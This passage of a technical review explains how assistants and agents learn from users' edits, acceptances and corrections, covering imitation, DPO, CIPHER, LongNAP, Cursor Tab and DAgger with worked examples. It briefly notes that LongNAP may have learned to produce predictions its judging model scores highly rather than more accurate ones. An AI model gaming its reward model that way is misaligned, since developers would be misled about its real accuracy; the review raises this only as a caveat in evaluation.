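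Now suppose Tom is a weak editor, who makes only 20% of the formal drafts friendly and 5% of the friendly drafts formal. The ratio of these rates is still 4, so the ideal hasn't changed, but an imitator would now write friendly emails only 27.5% of the time. The share of pairs that favour the friendly email is $0.18/0.185$, which is 97.3% again. If DPO fits that share exactly, it multiplies the reference model's odds of 1 to 9 by 36. The result is 4 to 1, so DPO reaches the ideal 80% with either editor.

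The theorem on preference training accordingly has no permanent remainder. It depends instead on coverage, which Misra and colleagues express as a number $C$. This compares the model's errors on pairs that include its own likely outputs with its errors on pairs like those in the log. If training leads the assistant to write kinds of email that the log hardly contains, $C$ is large. By the proof in the appendix, the number of records needed grows with the square of $C$, so tripling $C$ requires nine times as many. (The version in the main text omits the square.)

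The proof understates the harm weak editors do. It treats each edited text in the logged pairs as a new sample from the ideal assistant, which fits only an editor who always makes every needed correction. In the example, 55.5% of the strong editor's records contain a change, compared with 18.5% of the weak editor's, so the weak editor's log yields a third as many usable pairs. Measuring coverage on the actual pairs would repair the proof, but $C$ would then rise as editing got weaker. So preference training can overcome partial edits, but it needs a larger log.

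The theorem on cost training doesn't use the balance equation, so it also covers consistent users. One of its two conditions is that the reference model already writes good drafts now and then, because otherwise the log contains no evidence of their edit cost. The measure of this is the average squared ratio of the ideal assistant's probabilities to the reference model's, which is 6.4 in the example but would be 64 if the reference model wrote the friendly email only 1% of the time. The number of records needed to estimate the edit cost grows in proportion to this average.

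The cost function must also be simple. The theorem uses the eluder dimension to measure this, which is roughly the number of drafts whose costs you could learn, one after another, and still be surprised by the cost of the next. The eluder dimension is low for a cost that adds up a few features, such as length and formality, but it may not be low for a cost that depends on whether the email names the right meeting room.

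The cost theorem also assumes a cautious learner, one that assigns each draft the highest cost predicted by any function consistent with the log. This prevents a draft from getting a low predicted cost merely because the log contains nothing like it. Misra and colleagues say that computing this maximum is impractical in general.

A developer can also repeat the process to reduce the remainder left by imitation. If Tom edits the newly trained assistant's drafts and it trains on those edits, the share of friendly emails rises from 62.5% to 75.6% and then to 78.9% in the strong-editor example, and from 27.5% to 40.6% and then to 50.5% with the weak editor. Misra and colleagues prove that such a procedure keeps improving if each round collects more edits than the last, but they did not test it.

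### An experiment with strong and weak editors

For the experiment, Misra and colleagues adapted two tasks from Gao and colleagues, in which an assistant summarizes articles or writes emails based on them. The articles came from four kinds of source, including books, research papers and legislation. Each kind had its own list of style preferences, such as "question answering style" or "bullet points, parallel structure, brief". The assistant never saw these lists and wasn't told which kind of source an article came from, so it had to infer both from the text and the edits.

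A language model, Qwen 3 32B, played the user. As a strong editor, it revised each draft to satisfy the whole list of preferences, but as a weak editor it applied only a random subset. A text that satisfies the whole list also satisfies any subset, so both editors have the same ideal text. The assistant was the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, and the researchers logged 20,000 summaries and 10,000 emails with each editor.

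They trained on each log by imitation, by DPO and with a combined loss, which is the DPO loss plus the imitation loss times a weight $\lambda$. A fourth method chose among these three trained models during the test. They ran each 200-round test three times. The strong editor did all the editing in the tests, so the columns below differ only in who edited the training data. The figures are average edit costs, and lower is better.

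| Method | Summaries, strong editor | Summaries, weak editor | Emails, strong editor | Emails, weak editor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitation | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Combined loss | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Selection during the test | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

The results for imitation match the theory. On summaries, imitation cut edit cost by more than 40% when it learned from the strong editor, but by almost nothing when it learned from the weak one. On emails, it did only slightly worse with the weak editor. DPO's results on emails also fit the theory, since it did equally well with both editors and beat imitation each time.

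On summaries, DPO did worse with the strong editor's data than with the weak editor's, and worse than no training at all. Its edit cost was above 1, which is possible only when the edited text is longer than the draft, so at least some of its summaries needed a lot of added text. Misra and colleagues found that models trained with DPO or the combined loss tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit, so they cut off any output that repeated 200 characters in a row. The comparison is fair because they applied this rule to every method, but the DPO figures may partly reflect how well the cutoff worked. DPO's difficulty with nearly identical texts is unlikely to be the main cause here, since the editor changed most of each summary.

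The evidence that DPO copes better with weak editors comes mainly from the emails. On summaries, imitation had an edit cost of 0.93 and DPO 0.83, but imitation's result varied by 0.19 between runs, which is more than the gap between the two methods. When the researchers repeated the tests with Llama 3.3 70B as the simulated user, imitation scored 0.77 on summaries and DPO 0.78, but DPO still had a clear lead on emails from the weak editor, with 0.30 against imitation's 0.39.

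The large gains of the combined loss on summaries are much more convincing, and they held up with the new user, at 0.18 and 0.26. They also agree with Berger and colleagues' results from human editors' corrections. The combined model still made mistakes, such as writing questions and answers for a user who wanted foreshadowing and emojis, and plain prose for one who wanted questions and answers.

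On emails from the weak editor, however, the combined loss did no better than the untrained model. One possible cause is that the researchers chose $\lambda$ and the other settings to maximize the probability the model gave to 200 held-out edits. This is a test of imitation, and with a weak editor, a model can do well on it by learning to leave faults in place. A developer would do better to compare settings by the edit cost of new drafts, even with only a few dozen person-hours available.

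These results come from simulated users, which never get tired, skip a sentence or send a bad draft because they are in a hurry. The strong editor also changed nearly as many words as the summaries contained, which is closer to rewriting than to what Tom does. Misra and colleagues did not train a model on edit cost, saying that their cautious version was difficult to implement, so the experiment provides no evidence about how that method compares with imitation or preference training.

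### Letting users' edits pick the model

A developer may not know in advance which trained model will suit the people who use it. Misra and colleagues treat this as a bandit problem, named after slot machines, in which a gambler must find the best machine while paying for every try. Their method, which they call late ensembling, tries each model once. After that, it uses the model with the lowest value of

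$$\frac{C(\pi)}{N(\pi)} - \alpha\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N(\pi)}}$$

where $C(\pi)$ is the total edit cost of model $\pi$ so far, $N(\pi)$ is how often the bandit has used it, and $t$ is the current round. The first term is the model's average cost. The second gives models with few trials the benefit of the doubt.

Suppose that after 110 rounds, the combined model has an average edit cost of 0.21 over 100 drafts and the imitation model has an average of 0.54 over 10. With $\alpha = 0.5$, their values are 0.10 and 0.20, so the bandit stays with the combined model. With $\alpha = 1$, their values are −0.01 and −0.15, so the bandit tries the imitation model again.

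The constant therefore has to match the scale of the costs. Misra and colleagues set it to 150, roughly the untrained model's average edit cost, without tuning it. That value makes sense only if their bandit measured cost in changed words. On the scale in the table, 150 would be so much larger than the differences between models that the bandit would use them all about equally often.

Selection does worse than using a single model whenever that model is best throughout, because every trial of another model adds edits. On summaries from the strong editor, the edit cost of each draft was 0.87 higher with the DPO model than with the combined model, so 20 such drafts in 200 rounds would add 0.087 to the average. Selection also does poorly when the models perform similarly and the test is short. On emails from the strong editor, its edit cost averaged 0.42, no better than the worst of its three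 candidates, with a variation of 0.11 between runs.

The paper recommends selection for its worst-case performance. In its least favourable setting, selection trailed the best method by 0.159, the smallest such gap of any method, though the combined loss was practically tied at 0.161. Selection is more attractive when the users may differ from those in the log, since it can adapt without retraining.

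### What a changed word is worth

All of these results count changed words, which is a poor measure of how much a change matters. Suppose a draft to Priya says "The finance team has approved the budget" and Tom inserts "not" because they haven't. That edit changes one word, while his edits to the greeting and tone of the earlier email changed nine. A model trained on edit cost would treat the stiff greeting and tone as nine times as bad as the false statement, or more than that if the budget email is longer.

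DPO doesn't weight pairs by the number of changed words, so it avoids this error, but it also doesn't account for how serious the missing "not" was. In Misra and colleagues' theory, the ideal assistant that DPO approaches is still the one with the lowest edit cost once the KL penalty is included. Edit cost may also fall because people have stopped making corrections.

One alternative is to learn a measure of quality from edits. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025) describes a reward model for writing that scores drafts and their edited versions. In one example, experts ranked the best edited version of a paragraph first, a randomly chosen edited version second, and the first draft last. A developer could also have people grade how serious each change in a sample is, then give more weight to changes in names, dates, numbers and negations. Both methods take more work than counting words.

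### Edits of an older model's drafts

Edit distance can be even more misleading when the edits are old. *StalePO* (Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues, 2026) studied this at Amazon, where the available corrections were to translations by earlier systems. The new model, GPT-OSS 120B, already produced better translations than the corrected ones in most respects, but it still had some faults that the editors had fixed, such as overly formal Hindi.

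The corrections had stayed close to the old translations. Of about 24,000 Hindi examples, 55.3% were closer to the old system's output and 23.7% were closer to the new model's. The researchers trained on these examples, selected for improvements in style and punctuation, and measured the share of translations that passed all seven of an automated judge's checks. Imitation raised this share by 1.8 percentage points, and DPO lowered it by 0.4 points, which is within the variation between runs.

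Their own method raised it by 14.9 points. The method tends to lower the probability of both the old draft and its correction, but lowers the draft's more, so the model learns which faults to avoid without copying the corrected text. One penalty keeps the new model's own translation from becoming less likely, and another limits the change at each token. Without the token-level penalty, the gain was 7.4 points. Professional translators who checked 2,000 segments found a gain of 13.8 points from the full method. But accuracy fell by 5.4 points according to the automated judge and 3.5 according to the translators. On Turkish, where the researchers used all the corrections without selecting them, the overall gain was 4.6 points. Amazon did not allow them to publish the absolute pass rates, so it is hard to tell how much room there was to improve.

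When the researchers instead measured edit distance to the old corrections, imitation scored best, and the two methods with the largest gains in quality scored worst. The tests by Misra and colleagues avoid this problem because their simulated user edits each new draft. The problem remains for a developer who scores new drafts against a stored log, and for a system that uses similarity to stored edits as its reward.

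### A rule for choosing

If the model being trained wrote most of the drafts, and the edited versions are usually better than what it writes now, the combined loss is a sensible default. If the model can't yet do the task, the developer should start with imitation. The developer should also train a model with DPO alone and compare the two models on new drafts, because the combined loss failed on emails from the weak editor.

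Imitation alone is reasonable if the edits are thorough. To check this, a developer can give a sample of edited texts to a second editor who doesn't know that someone has already corrected them. If the second editor finds few real faults, imitation will probably get close to what users want, and it is easier to run than DPO. If many faults remain, the developer should rely more on preference pairs, provided that the log covers the kinds of text the new model will write. If it doesn't, it is better to collect a new round of edits on the new model's drafts.

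Imitating old edits is a mistake if the current model's own outputs beat them in a blind comparison. Dhaipule and colleagues recommend imitation only where the corrected text is a real improvement on what the model can do. Their method is worth trying when the old edits are better in only a few respects, though the evidence for it comes from one company's translations.

Training on edit cost makes sense only under narrower conditions. The log must contain varied drafts, including some good ones, a few features must predict the edit cost, and the number of changed words must reflect how serious the faults are. Routine messages with a fixed format might qualify, but medical notes would not. Even for routine messages, no result in the experiment by Misra and colleagues supports choosing edit cost over the combined loss. Edit cost is safer for choosing between trained models, as long as someone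 separately checks the drafts for factual errors and the test runs long enough for its benefits to outweigh the harm of having weaker models write some of the drafts.

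## Building a model of the user from edits and actions

Fine-tuning on Tom's edits changes the assistant's parameters, but neither Tom nor the developer can tell from those parameters what the assistant has learned about him. The developer can instead use the edits to build an explicit model of Tom. This model may consist of written statements, such as "uses first names with colleagues", which the assistant reads before it drafts. Or it may predict Tom's next action and adjust when the prediction is wrong.

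### Describing the preference in words

*Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) introduced PRELUDE, a framework for learning from written edits. The assistant uses past edits to infer a description of what the user likes, and tries to minimize the total editing the user does over many drafts. The paper's algorithm, CIPHER, doesn't change the language model's parameters, because fine-tuning a separate model for each of millions of users would be expensive and could undo safety properties the developer had tested before release.

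When a new request arrives, CIPHER works as follows:

1. It turns the request into a vector and finds the past requests with the most similar vectors, either one or five of them.
2. It looks up the preference stored with each of these. If there are several, a language model condenses them into one short phrase.
3. The assistant writes a draft with that phrase in its prompt.
4. If the user changes little or nothing, CIPHER stores the same phrase with the new request. If the user changes more than a set amount, a language model reads both versions, describes the preference behind the edit, and CIPHER stores that description instead.

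After Tom edits the first email, CIPHER might store "informal greeting, concise" alongside the request about the budget meeting. It should retrieve that phrase when he next writes to a colleague and a different one when he writes to the tax office.

The rule for small edits is sensible because a language model asked to explain an almost empty edit would conclude that the user has no preferences, when in fact the phrase had just produced a good draft. But if Tom sent the draft without reading it, CIPHER attaches an untested phrase to another request, and the phrase can then spread to later ones.

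Gao and colleagues tested CIPHER on the two tasks that Misra and colleagues later adapted. The assistant summarized five kinds of text and wrote emails from four kinds of notes, and the user had a different preference for each kind. GPT-4 simulated the user. It first checked whether each draft satisfied the preference and edited only the drafts that didn't, because without this check it edited every draft. The table shows how many tokens GPT-4 changed over 200 rounds, averaged over three runs. Where the researchers tried several settings of a method, the table gives the result for the best setting on each task.

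| Method | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| One description for all documents | 57,915 | 26,852 |
| Five similar past edits in the prompt | 38,560 | 30,949 |
| CIPHER | 32,974 | 8,391 |
| The true preference in the prompt | 6,573 | 1,851 |

CIPHER cut the edit cost by just under a third on summaries and by 73% on emails. Based on the last row, it achieved 37% of the possible reduction on summaries and 78% on emails.

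A single description for all documents did worse on summaries than no learning. This user wanted bullet points for encyclopedia articles and a children's story for news, so a description that suited one kind of text made summaries of the others worse. Showing the assistant the past edits themselves helped with summaries but hardly helped with emails. On summaries it also used more than twice as many tokens as CIPHER, because whole drafts are longer than short phrases.

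Gao and colleagues also point out that users can read a description and change it. If CIPHER infers from Tom's email that he dislikes politeness, he can delete that statement instead of correcting one brusque draft after another. Their experiment did not test whether people would do this or whether it would help.

### How often the description is wrong

Gao and colleagues checked the descriptions by measuring whether each one was closer in wording to the correct preset preference than to those for other kinds of document. Depending on the setting, the correct preference was the closest match in 48% to 57% of rounds for summaries and 36% to 49% for emails. Guessing would give 20% for summaries and 25% for emails. So CIPHER wrote about half or more of its drafts from a description that best matched a preference for another kind of document.

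This is a rough test, since a description can pass it and still leave out half of what the user wants. The researchers examined failures on summaries by hand and found that most arose when the model interpreted a single edit. It often missed that the user wanted short texts and had trouble noticing that the user had changed the narration to the second person. The prompt may have contributed, since it asked for a short phrase and only for "widely used" preferences. Condensing five phrases into one then tended to remove whatever specific detail remained.

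The email results are also hard to explain. The setting with the lowest edit cost had the least accurate descriptions, at 36%. About 26% of the past emails that CIPHER retrieved were of the same kind as the new one, which is no better than random selection. The preferences for different kinds of email may overlap enough for one description to improve several kinds, but that can't be the whole explanation, because a single description for all emails did much worse. *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (2025) identifies a related problem with PRELUDE. The assistant has to recognise the kind of document before it can apply the right preference, and this is a separate task from inferring the preference.

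All these figures come from a simulated user. Gao and colleagues also had three people edit 20 summaries each, but told them which preferences to follow, so this didn't test whether CIPHER could infer people's own preferences.

Gröner and Chiou (2026) tested that with simpler methods in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*. One assistant kept a running list of inferred preferences, and another saw the user's last five edits. When GPT-4o played the user, both did better after a single edit than an assistant that didn't learn, but neither improved further. The researchers then asked people to revise ten summaries each, either for children or for busy managers. The summaries from the assistant that saw past edits did not improve significantly, while those from the assistant with the list did. However, all eight people in the list group had mostly just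 cut sentences, and the researchers suspected that they were tired or not very interested in the task. Gröner and Chiou concluded that neither method had helped.

In one case, the model correctly wrote that a user had "shortened the summary significantly", but it didn't record the length of either version, and later summaries were no shorter. The descriptions contained little about which parts people had removed or why. The simulated user was easier to learn from because its style was more extreme and consistent. Summaries for children averaged 157 tokens after its edits, compared with 88 after people's edits.

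The study is too small to rule out a benefit. The researchers recruited 76 people but analysed only 30, and those they excluded included 16 who left the first summary unchanged. The researchers also left out CIPHER's retrieval step, though it was less necessary because each person wrote for only one audience.

Neither study asked people why they had made an edit and compared their answers with the model's, so it is unknown how often models misjudge real people's reasons. The simulated figures give some idea, but they are probably optimistic because simulated users apply their preferences more consistently than people do.

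### Letting people correct the description

Such descriptions are often wrong, but *From Weights to Words* (2026) provides encouraging evidence that people can correct them. Its method infers people's preferences from their choices instead of from edited texts, describes these preferences in words and lets people edit the description. In two preregistered experiments, one on moral dilemmas with 450 participants and one on choosing films with 449, the participants' edits made the model better at predicting choices it hadn't seen.

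Another safeguard is to ask before using a preference. *Designing with Cinematic Language* (2026) describes a video editor that gathers evidence from the settings people change and the changes they undo. When a similar task comes up, it shows the preferences that might apply, and the user confirms or dismisses each one. Tom's assistant could ask in the same way whether to leave out the opening pleasantry. He could then correct a wrong guess with a click instead of an edit, but he would soon tire of answering the question for every email.

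In *DoubleAgents*, Long, Zhang and colleagues (2026) were more cautious about inferring the reasons for edits. Their system helps people organize seminars by planning whom to contact, drafting the emails and tracking replies, while the organizer approves or edits each step. After each edit, a language model briefly summarizes what changed and when. Its instructions include "Do not infer motives". For emails, it records only changes to format and style, because changes to content, such as a different date, usually apply only to that email. A typical record is that the organizer replaced "Best regards" with "Thanks" when first asking a speaker about dates.

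This keeps invented motives out of the record, but the system still has to generalize from it. A record that Tom wrote "Hi Priya" doesn't show whether he would also write "Hi" to the finance director. DoubleAgents leaves this decision to the model that drafts the next email and instructs it to "be smart" about which recipients a past style edit suits.

The system also has general rules, which the organizer can read, change and delete. When a reply raises something that no rule covers, the system stops and asks the organizer. In one example, a speaker asks to present over Zoom, the organizer types "Zoom is allowed", and the system adds a rule that permits Zoom for other speakers. This rule is broader than the organizer's answer, which concerned one speaker, but the organizer can narrow it.

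In a test with 100 messages, the system was right 93% of the time about whether it needed to ask. It was worse at picking the rules that applied to a situation, scoring 0.70 out of 1 on a measure that combines precision and recall. Long and colleagues report no accuracy figure for the summaries of edits.

Ten people used DoubleAgents on two consecutive days to schedule seminars with simulated speakers. On a seven-point scale, their reported reliance on the system rose from 4.90 to 5.75 and their reported effort fell from 3.20 to 1.88, though the fall in effort narrowly missed statistical significance. Practice may explain some of these changes, since the study had no comparison group. Two organizers later used the system for three real events and approved every action themselves. One of them still wanted to rehearse with simulated speakers before each event, because real replies kept creating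 situations the rules didn't cover.

### Learning from a wrong prediction

A written description of a user can contain only what a person or model has put into words. Tom may never mention that he checks his calendar before replying to an invitation, but a model that predicts his actions can learn this by comparing each prediction with the record of what he did.

Suppose a draft opens with "I hope you are well", and the model gives a probability of 0.7 that Tom will accept the sentence, 0.2 that he will delete it and 0.1 that he will do something else. The model has a score $z_i$ for each action and converts these scores to probabilities:

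$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If Tom takes action $k$, the log-loss is

$$L = -\ln p_k = -z_k + \ln \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

To find out how to change the scores, we differentiate the loss with respect to each of them. The derivative of the second term is $p_i$. The first term contributes −1 for the action Tom took and nothing for the others. With $o_i$ equal to 1 for the action he took and 0 for the rest, the result is

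$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i} = p_i - o_i$$

The gradient is therefore the predicted probability minus the observed one. If Tom deletes the sentence, the gradient is 0.7 for accepting, −0.8 for deleting and 0.1 for anything else. Training moves each score in the opposite direction, so the score for deleting rises and the other two fall. With a step size of 1, the probabilities become 0.39, 0.50 and 0.10. In a real network, the scores depend on shared parameters, so the same update also changes predictions for similar emails.

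The surprise of an action is its negative log-probability in bits, which is 2.32 for the deletion. If Tom had accepted the sentence, the surprise would have been 0.51 bits and the gradient would have been −0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. That correction would have been smaller because the model had assigned a higher probability to accepting the sentence than to deleting it.

An approval label contains less of this. If the log records only that Tom did not accept the sentence, the model has to treat deleting it and doing something else as one event with a probability of 0.3:

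| Record | Surprise | Gradient for accept | Gradient for delete | Gradient for other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tom deleted the sentence | 2.32 bits | 0.7 | −0.8 | 0.1 |
| Tom did not accept it | 1.74 bits | 0.7 | −0.47 | −0.23 |

Both records lower the score for accepting by the same amount. But the label raises the scores of both alternatives in proportion to the probabilities the model already gave them, so it can't correct a wrong estimate of what Tom does instead of accepting. The label lacks the 0.58 bits of information about which alternative he took.

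A surprising action doesn't always mean the prediction was wrong. If Tom deletes this sentence from one email in five, 0.2 was the right probability. When his true frequencies are $q_i$, the average gradient is $p_i - q_i$, so training stops changing the scores once the predictions match the frequencies. In this example, the average surprise would then still be 1.16 bits. Training on more emails of the same sort won't reduce it, but giving the model more information about each email might. If Tom deletes the sentence only when he writes to colleagues, adding the recipient to the model's input will remove part of the uncertainty.

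### Predicting a month of phone use

Actions on a phone are too varied for a short list of options, so a model may have to predict them in words. It might predict "opens the messaging app" when the record has "switches to messages", and log-loss would penalize the difference in wording. Shaikh and colleagues avoided this problem in LongNAP, the phone predictor described earlier, by rewarding predictions that were similar in meaning to the recorded action.

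The researchers took their data from an existing archive of screenshots, selecting people who used their phones for at least an hour a day. A model that handles both images and text turned 1.9 million screenshots into about 360,000 short descriptions of actions. For each person, the researchers trained LongNAP on the first two weeks of data, validated it on the third, and tested it on the fourth.

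LongNAP makes a prediction in two stages. It first writes a brief note about what the person seems to be doing and uses it to search a memory of its earlier notes. If the person has just received reviews of a research paper, the search might find a note that they usually divide such work among co-authors. LongNAP then writes a new note that draws on the earlier ones, and bases its prediction on the new note. During training, it does this four times for each moment and stores the note from the best attempt in its memory.

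LongNAP's average similarity of 0.38 beat both supervised fine-tuning, which uses log-loss, and Gemini 3.0 Flash, a commercial model that reached 0.27 when the researchers gave it relevant parts of the person's history. In a test with five of the users, LongNAP scored 0.30 without its notes and 0.32 without its memory, while fine-tuning averaged 0.20 for the same five people. The notes and the memory both helped, but much of the advantage over fine-tuning remained when either was missing. This suggests that scoring by meaning was an important part of the improvement.

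Some people were more predictable than others, with scores from 0.30 to 0.46. One of the two most predictable users spent nearly all their phone time on online surveys, and plain fine-tuning already reached 0.40 for that person. When the researchers trained LongNAP on ten people and tested it on five others, it did only 13% better than Gemini with access to their history. Most of what it learns about one person apparently doesn't carry over to others.

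The scores have two weaknesses. First, the same Gemini model supplied the training reward and the test score, so LongNAP may have learned to make predictions that model scores highly, even if they are not more accurate. This is less worrying because LongNAP also won 79% of its comparisons when two of the researchers judged the predictions. Second, a model wrote the record of what people did, so some of LongNAP's apparent misses may be errors in that record. The researchers checked this kind of labelling against their own descriptions of three short computer sessions. The generated descriptions scored 0.60 for similarity without keyboard and mouse data, which the phone archive also lacked.

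LongNAP's notes often describe a person's habits and preferences, much as CIPHER's phrases do. The notes improve LongNAP's predictions, but Shaikh and colleagues leave open whether the notes themselves are accurate. A note that someone procrastinates could help predict a delay even if the person was waiting for a reply.

The method also reveals far more about people than their edits do. Screenshots of everything on a phone include bank balances and private messages. The researchers analysed the screenshots on secure servers with an ethics board's approval. They suggest running such models on people's own devices, which would keep the data private, but the models would have to be small enough to run there.

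### Training on acceptance alone

Cursor Tab, a feature of the code editor Cursor, predicts a programmer's next edit after every keystroke or cursor movement. If it is confident enough, it shows the edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing Tab. The post *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain et al., 2025) explains how the company trains the model. Although the model predicts an edit, its reward depends on whether the programmer accepts it.

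In the simplified version that Jain gives, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25 and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer will accept a suggestion with probability $p$, the expected reward for showing it is

$$0.75p - 0.25(1 - p) = p - 0.25$$

The expected reward is positive only when $p$, the chance that the user accepts the suggestion, is above 0.25. A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance earns 0.15 on average, so the model should show it. One with a 10% chance loses 0.15 on average, so the model should show nothing. The model thus learns when to make a suggestion without needing a separate program to filter its output. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and whether the model can go on to suggest edits elsewhere in the code.

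For each suggestion, the update multiplies the gradient of its log-probability by its reward, so an accepted suggestion becomes more likely and a rejected one less likely. The calculation is valid only for suggestions from the current version of the model. Cursor therefore has to release each new version to users and collect their reactions before the next update, a cycle that took 1.5 to 2 hours when Jain wrote. Few companies could do this, but Cursor can because Tab handles over 400 million requests a day. Cursor later also used reinforcement learning from live use to train its coding agent.

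Jain reports that the new model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher accept rate. If both figures are relative changes, programmers who used to accept 30 of every 100 suggestions would now see 79 and still accept about 30. Having about 21 fewer interruptions would help someone trying to concentrate. But these are the company's own figures, and they don't measure whether programmers kept the accepted code or finished their work sooner.

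What a programmer types after rejecting a suggestion would add the information that the reward leaves out. Say Tab suggests `total = price * quantity` and the programmer rejects it. Three different things might happen next:

- The programmer types `total = price * quantity * (1 + tax)`. The suggestion was nearly right and lacked only the tax.
- The programmer types the suggested line by hand. The suggestion was right, and the rejection is misleading.
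- The programmer moves to another file. The code may have been fine, but the suggestion came at the wrong time.

The simplified rule gives all three −0.25. With the typed code, a developer could form a preference pair in the first case, reverse the penalty in the second and, in the third, train only the decision about when to make a suggestion. Typed code would also help when the model shows no suggestion. The reward is then 0 whether the hidden suggestion was right or wrong, but the programmer's next edit would often make clear which it was. NES, the code predictor mentioned earlier, already rewards similarity to developers' actual edits.

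However, typed code is harder to interpret than a press of the Tab key. A programmer may take ten minutes to finish a function and change the plan twice, so someone has to decide how much of the typing counts as a response to the suggestion. Accepting a suggestion is a cruder signal, but at Cursor's scale it is plentiful and available immediately.

### When people see the prediction

Unlike LongNAP in the phone study, Tab shows people its predictions, just before they act. The programmer's next edit is then partly a reaction to the suggestion, so it no longer shows what they would have typed without it.

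Suppose Tom, on his own, would sign 70% of his emails with "Best" and 30% with "Kind regards". The assistant always proposes "Kind regards". Four times out of five, Tom leaves the sign-off unchanged without thinking, and otherwise he writes whichever he prefers that day. "Kind regards" will then appear in $0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.3$, or 86%, of his emails. A predictor trained on those emails will give "Kind regards" a probability of 0.86, and the assistant will keep proposing it.

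The predictor will also seem very accurate. It is right 86% of the time, although the best possible guess about Tom's own choice would be right only 70%. A developer who looks only at accuracy would see an improvement, even though the assistant has made Tom write less like himself.

Corrections can reveal Tom's real preference, provided that the assistant sometimes proposes "Best" too. He changes "Kind regards" to "Best" in $0.2 \times 0.7$, or 14%, of cases and "Best" to "Kind regards" in 6%. The ratio of these rates is 7 to 3, the same as his own ratio of "Best" to "Kind regards". This is an example of the balance equation from Misra and colleagues, which holds here because Tom is equally inattentive to both sign-offs. Real people may not be.

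It is unclear how large this effect is outside such examples, but people do seem to settle for what they are shown. Gröner and Chiou found that participants often cut parts of a summary without rephrasing the rest, and interpreted this as participants making the smallest change that would do. The students who corrected machine translations for Kreutzer and colleagues also kept much of the machine's wording. Asking people to write from scratch would avoid the problem, but would make the assistant useless to them.

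The influence is even stronger when software acts on its predictions. Shaikh and colleagues released SleepWalk, a demonstration in which an agent carries out the actions that LongNAP predicts. They also released a version of LongNAP that trains continuously as someone uses a computer. If a person ran both at once, LongNAP could train on the agent's actions as though they were the person's, and its predictions would look correct because the agent had carried them out. To prevent this, the log would have to record whether the person or the agent performed each action.

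It should also record what the person saw. A developer can then withhold the prediction at a small, random share of moments and compare what people do with and without it. If the assistant left the sign-off blank in 5% of 1,000 emails, the developer could use the 50 that Tom completed himself to estimate his preference for "Best" to within about 13 percentage points. That is easily precise enough to detect that he uses "Kind regards" much less often when the assistant doesn't suggest it. The moments when Tab shows nothing can't replace this test because they aren't random. They tend to be the moments when the model's prediction of what the programmer will do is least certain.

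## Corrections made while a robot or agent is working

Tom edits a finished draft, so he can fix its mistakes before they have any consequences. A robot or software agent takes many actions in a row, and each one changes the situation it faces next. After a few mistakes, it may be in a situation that its training examples never covered. A person who steps in at that moment provides a training example for that situation.

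### Where demonstrations run out

A policy is the part of a system that chooses the next action from what the system currently observes. The simplest way to train one is to record an expert and imitate the recorded actions. But if the expert is a driver who always keeps to the middle of the road, the recordings contain no examples of steering back from the edge. A policy that drifts to the edge is then likely to make a second mistake, which takes it further from anything in the recordings.

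Suppose a policy makes a mistake in one step out of 1,000 while the situation is familiar, but gets every step wrong after its first mistake. On average, it will get 4.9 steps wrong in a 100-step task and 18.8 in a 200-step task, nearly four times as many. If it recovered immediately from each mistake, the averages would be 0.1 and 0.2.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the general form of this problem. Let $J$ be the expected total cost of a task with $T$ steps, each of which costs between 0 and 1. If a policy $\pi$ disagrees with the expert $\pi^*$ at a rate of $\epsilon$ in the states the expert visits, then

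$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2 \epsilon$$

In some problems the extra cost does grow with the square of $T$. More demonstrations of the same kind may lower $\epsilon$, but they don't teach the policy what to do in states the expert never reaches.

### Labelling the learner's own mistakes

Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. An expert performs the task, and a first policy learns to imitate the recorded actions.
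2. The current policy performs the task, mistakes included, while a program records every state it reaches.
3. For each of those states, the expert gives the action they would have taken.
4. The program adds these labelled states to all the earlier data and trains a new policy on the whole collection.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat for a set number of rounds, and the developer keeps the policy that does best in validation.

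In step 2, the program can also let the expert act at randomly chosen moments, often at first and less often in later rounds. Otherwise, the many mistakes of early policies would fill the data with states a better policy never reaches.

Each label in step 3 is a correction, because the expert replaces the action the policy proposed. DAgger trains only on the replacement, so its training step is still imitation. DAgger differs from ordinary imitation in where the states come from.

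With enough rounds, roughly in proportion to $uT$, at least one of the policies satisfies

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + u\,T\,\epsilon_N + O(1)$$

Here $\epsilon_N$ is the error of the best single policy on all the states encountered during training, and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes every action afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, $u$ is small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to $T$. If a mistake is irreversible, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the guarantee is no better than for plain imitation. The proof also assumes a strongly convex loss, which large neural networks don't have, so for modern systems it explains why DAgger should help but doesn't guarantee that it will.

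Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game whose track floats in space, so the kart can fall off. A person provided the steering labels. When the policy only imitated the person's own laps, adding more laps didn't reduce falls, because the laps were nearly all alike. With DAgger and about 1,000 labelled moments per round, the kart almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after 15.

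A second test used Super Mario Bros., with a planning program that could read the game's internal state as the expert. The planner always jumped over obstacles from a distance, so a policy that imitated it would get stuck when it ended up beside one. DAgger's early policies got stuck too, but the planner then labelled those moments, and later policies learned to get free.

### Letting the person decide when to take over

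A planner can label any state with an action, but people find this harder. If a driver turns a wheel that has no effect on the car, they can't tell whether they are turning it far enough. If control switches back and forth at random, the car seems to respond late, and drivers may overcorrect. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) therefore lets the driver decide when to take over. The driver watches the policy, takes the wheel when the situation looks unsafe, and hands back control once the car is safe again. Only the driver's actions during these takeovers go into the training data.

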